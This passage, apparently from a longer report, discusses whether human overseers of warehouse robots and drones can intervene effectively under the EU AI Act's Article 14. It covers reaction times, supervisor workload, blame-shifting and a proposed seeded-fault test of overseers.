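Explanations can still be useful. An accurate early signal, such as a beam on the floor, can give an overseer time that reading a paragraph of reasoning would use up. A provider who adds an explanation should measure separately how people respond when it is right and when it is wrong. If they step in more often only when the explanation indicates a problem, they have learned to obey the display and would miss failures it doesn't show.

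### Time and power to act

Even an attentive overseer may be too slow. In the experiment with the stove, the operator stopped a failing attempt about two seconds after it had gone wrong. In the warehouse near miss, the overseer had about 1.8 seconds to press the button, so someone who reacted at the operator's speed would have been too late. The comparison is imperfect, because nobody was in danger from the stove and the operator could wait before stopping the attempt.

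The automatic monitor detected eight of the 11 stove failures, typically two seconds before the operator stopped the arm, with one false alarm. In a second task, with two cups, it detected every failure involving the second cup and none involving the first. Such a monitor could give an overseer more time to act, but an overseer who waited for its alarm would miss the failures it did not detect.

People overseeing robots can have limited options as well as limited time. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. A support system offered each person six, four, two or one of six possible actions, always including the right one. People with one option chose better than the rest, but those with two did no better than those with six. Participants could also reject every option, but they did so in fewer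 than 2% of decisions.

The group that performed best therefore had almost nothing to decide. In that case the support system might as well have acted by itself, and Faas and colleagues ask whether the law should require human oversight at all when the person adds so little.

### One person, several robots

Companies will want each remote supervisor to watch as many robots as possible. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates the resulting workload from tests with a single physical robot:

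ρ = N × T_int / T_auto

Here N is the number of robots, T_int is the time a person spends helping one robot, and T_auto is the time over which that robot needs the help. In a task with test tubes, a person stepped in for 42 seconds during 1,365 seconds of operation, so ten such robots would keep one supervisor busy 30.8% of the time. In the easiest of the four tasks, the figure was 8.5%.

If robots need help at random moments, a supervisor with a workload of 30.8% will already be helping another robot when nearly a third of the requests arrive. The delay does little harm if the waiting robot can pause, as the paper proposes, but it would be dangerous if an arm kept moving. The workload can also be higher in actual use. During a 14-minute session in *Recova*, four robot stations ran at once, and people controlled them for 11% of the stations' combined time. One person doing all of that work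 would be busy for about 44% of the session.

Both figures leave out the time a supervisor spends looking for problems. Suppose the supervisor looks at ten video feeds in turn, for one second each. In the near miss, network delays would leave a remote supervisor 1.3 seconds to act, and recognising the danger and pressing the button might take one second. The supervisor would therefore have to be looking at the right feed within the first 0.3 seconds of the swing. The chance of that is (1 + 0.3) / 10, or 13%.

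Researchers have not found a general limit on how many robots one person can oversee. Bolarinwa, Giuliani and Bremner (2025), in *Should we get involved?*, cite an earlier simulation in which one operator could control up to three robots, but its operators were software. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, consider a universal limit impractical because the number depends on the task, the controls and how the robots behave.

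Hunt and colleagues showed 34 people seven-second clips of four to 24 simulated drones. One drone disappeared in each clip, and people had to name its colour. Adding two or four drones from one clip to the next had little consistent effect on accuracy, but adding eight or more lowered it. Handing a warehouse supervisor eight extra robots at once when a colleague goes on break may therefore be riskier than handing them over gradually.

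*Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remotely operated vehicles, raises the related question of how many additional operators a control room needs while one is busy with a takeover. A control room supervising ten warehouse robots might need one, who would watch the other nine feeds until the first operator is free.

### Willingness to step in

An overseer who stops a robot at the right moment will usually also stop it many times unnecessarily. Suppose a robot arm makes 1,000 swings a day and one in 10,000 is dangerous. An excellent overseer recognises 90% of the dangerous swings and mistakes only one in 1,000 safe swings for dangerous. Over ten days, the overseer will make about one necessary stop and ten needless ones. About 11 in 12 stops are therefore needless, and a manager who looks only at lost production will see an employee who is usually wrong.

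Paperwork can also discourage overseers from intervening. Sterz and colleagues warn that someone who must file a report after each override may avoid overriding when the decision would be hard to justify. The one-tap list of reasons in the warehouse log should therefore include "it looked wrong".

Experience can also make people wait longer. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to supervise a simulated robot that explored four tunnels and got stuck in each. Novices stepped in significantly earlier than intermediate and experienced users, who gave the robot more time to free itself. Only five participants were experienced, and all of them knew that the robot might need help. Waiting avoids needless interruptions in a tunnel but could use up the 1.8 seconds beside a robot arm, so training for experienced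 staff should include cases in which waiting is a mistake.

### The objection that oversight shifts blame

If people often cannot prevent the harm, a duty of oversight may mainly determine who gets blamed for it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person blamed in this way a "moral crumple zone", an idea close to Fink's "liability sponge". The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but here a person takes the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it.

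The Tempe crash is a partial example. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, while the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver had clearly neglected the job, but the safety board also criticised Uber for doing too little about its drivers' complacency, and the company had earlier cut the crew from two people to one.

The drone experiment suggests that overseers may accept such blame. In the last round, every available action led to a crash. Participants with two, four or six options felt responsible for a crash they could not have prevented, and more so than participants with only one option. A company could exploit this by giving overseers a few buttons that make no real difference.

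Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy, makes a broader criticism. According to Sterz and colleagues, Green reviewed 41 policy documents and found that they call for human oversight despite little evidence that people can provide it. Green also worries that oversight helps to legitimise flawed systems. This second problem is more serious, because an ineffective overseer makes the warehouse more dangerous if their presence persuades an authority to accept a faster arm or a worse detector. A post on Verfassungsblog (2025), a forum on constitutional law, similarly warns that the EU's rules on human involvement risk providing only the appearance of oversight.

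Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) add in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the problem may worsen over time, because long use of automation erodes the skills overseers need. Their paper is about software agents, but a worker who hasn't steered a gripper for a year will probably also be slow to take over from a robot.

### Replies to the objection

Article 14 requires human oversight to be effective, so a provider who relies on an overseer with no realistic chance of preventing an injury is in breach. In principle, this makes the company that designed the impossible task responsible, but in practice it depends on someone checking whether the task is possible.

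Better interfaces can make oversight more manageable. *Attune* (Zhou, Hong and Porfirio, 2026) describes a tool that records where an operator looks while watching two robots, then asks the operator why their gaze moved. In the paper's hospital example, when one robot is doing something risky, the others should avoid conspicuous movements so that the operator's attention stays on it. According to the paper, designers still lack empirical guidance on how to achieve this.

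Another answer is to share the work between overseers. In *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026), 20 people worked in pairs with a physical nursing robot, one beside it and one at a remote screen. A program learned how well each person handled different failures and divided new ones between them to balance the workload. The design of the job also matters. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) connects the four conditions of Sterz and colleagues to ordinary principles of job design, such as autonomy, stimulating work and a role the person finds meaningful. In a warehouse, this could mean swapping overseers every half hour and letting them help investigate the near misses they report.

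These measures cost money, and a warehouse firm may have no legal duty to take them. Because the Commission's mandate for machinery omits Article 26, any such duty would have to come from general workplace safety law.

Others would rely less on the individual overseer. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that the quality of oversight depends on relationships among the people around a system, not only on one person's relationship with the machine. For example, a floor worker's report of a near miss does little good if the safety engineer never reads it. Green wants institutions to produce evidence that people can oversee a system before the law relies on that oversight. Green's proposal is the most convincing reply because, if the oversight job cannot be done, institutions would find out before anyone is hurt.

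### Checklists and experiments

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, by Markus Langer and two other researchers, compares two ways to produce such evidence. One is a checklist, which an auditor uses to confirm, for example, that a stop button exists and that the overseer has had adequate training and has been told about automation bias. A checklist audit is cheap and easy to repeat, but the physicians in the heart-sound study could have passed a similar one and still followed a failing AI.

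The alternative is an experiment in which overseers supervise the system for a set time while researchers record whether they detect errors and step in correctly. This measures what Article 14 is meant to achieve, but it is expensive, requires experts in psychology or human-computer interaction, and may produce results that don't apply well to a different workplace. Small firms would find it particularly hard. Without testable standards, however, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, and a company could justify its choice afterwards as the best available.

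The paper suggests combining checklists and experiments, using an experiment where a checklist gives no clear result. For robots, it makes more sense to choose the method according to the question. A checklist is enough to establish whether the stop button is within reach and whether the overseer may use it without asking permission. An experiment is needed to establish whether people press it in time, whenever the provider relies on them to prevent an injury.

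### A test for the warehouse robot

The robot's maker could turn the exercise with the kneeling dummy into a measured test of floor workers, using faults that the testers cause on purpose ("seeded faults"). The figures here are illustrative.

1. **People.** Ten warehouse workers who have had the normal training each oversee the robot for three full shifts. The maker's own engineers do not take part, since they know the robot too well.
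2. **Faults.** Once per shift, at a random time, the testers slide the dummy into the arm's path. More frequent faults would keep the workers unrealistically alert.
3. **Time limit.** A stop counts only if the worker presses the button within 1.8 seconds of the start of the swing. A later stop counts as a miss.
4. **Needless stops.** The testers also count stops when nothing was wrong. Otherwise, a worker who stopped every swing would get a perfect score.
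5. **Pass mark.** The workers must stop the arm in time in all 30 cases.

Thirty successes without a miss give 95% confidence, by the same calculation as for the dropped boxes, that the true success rate is at least about 90%. A single miss would lower that bound to 85%. The calculation assumes the 30 cases are independent, which is optimistic with only ten people, because a worker who misses one fault may well miss the next.

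Even a pass would leave a considerable risk. The detector in the sample instructions missed 24 of 300 kneeling adults, or 8%. If overseers miss 10% of the cases the detector misses, both would fail in 0.8% of swings towards someone kneeling. At 40 such swings a week, the arm would hit a person about once every three weeks. The maker would still need a fence, a second sensor or an arm too slow and weak to injure anyone. The real figure could be worse if a remote supervisor watches through the detector's cameras, since a carton that hides a colleague from the detector would also hide them from the supervisor.

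Remote supervisors need a different version of the test. The testers could insert recorded misses into the live video of ten robots, and sometimes make two robots fail at once. *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (2025) used such a double takeover with two simulated ground vehicles. It also paused the simulation five times to ask people what they perceived, how they understood the situation and what they expected next. Answers to such questions would help the maker distinguish a supervisor who did not see the danger from one who saw but misunderstood it.

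The same set-up can show whether explanations help. Half of the supervisors, chosen at random, would see the robot's stated reason for each movement. In some of the seeded faults, that reason would be wrong. If these supervisors did better than the rest when the reasons were correct but worse when they were wrong, the maker would have to weigh the benefit against how often the robot gives wrong reasons in normal use.

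Workers who know about the test will probably be more attentive than usual, so the results are likely to overstate how well they normally monitor the robot. The firm should also promise not to discipline anyone for missing a fault, because otherwise the results will reflect workers' fear of the manager as well as their attention to the robot.

How often to repeat such a test is an open question. Langer and the other two researchers mention updates and staff changes as possible occasions. For the warehouse robot, a new picking policy that moves the arm in unfamiliar ways should require a full repeat, because workers may no longer recognise a dangerous swing. A new overseer could take a shorter test with a few seeded faults before working alone. Before raising the arm's speed, the firm should repeat the test with the shorter time limit, and it should stop counting the overseer as a safeguard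 if people can no longer meet that limit.
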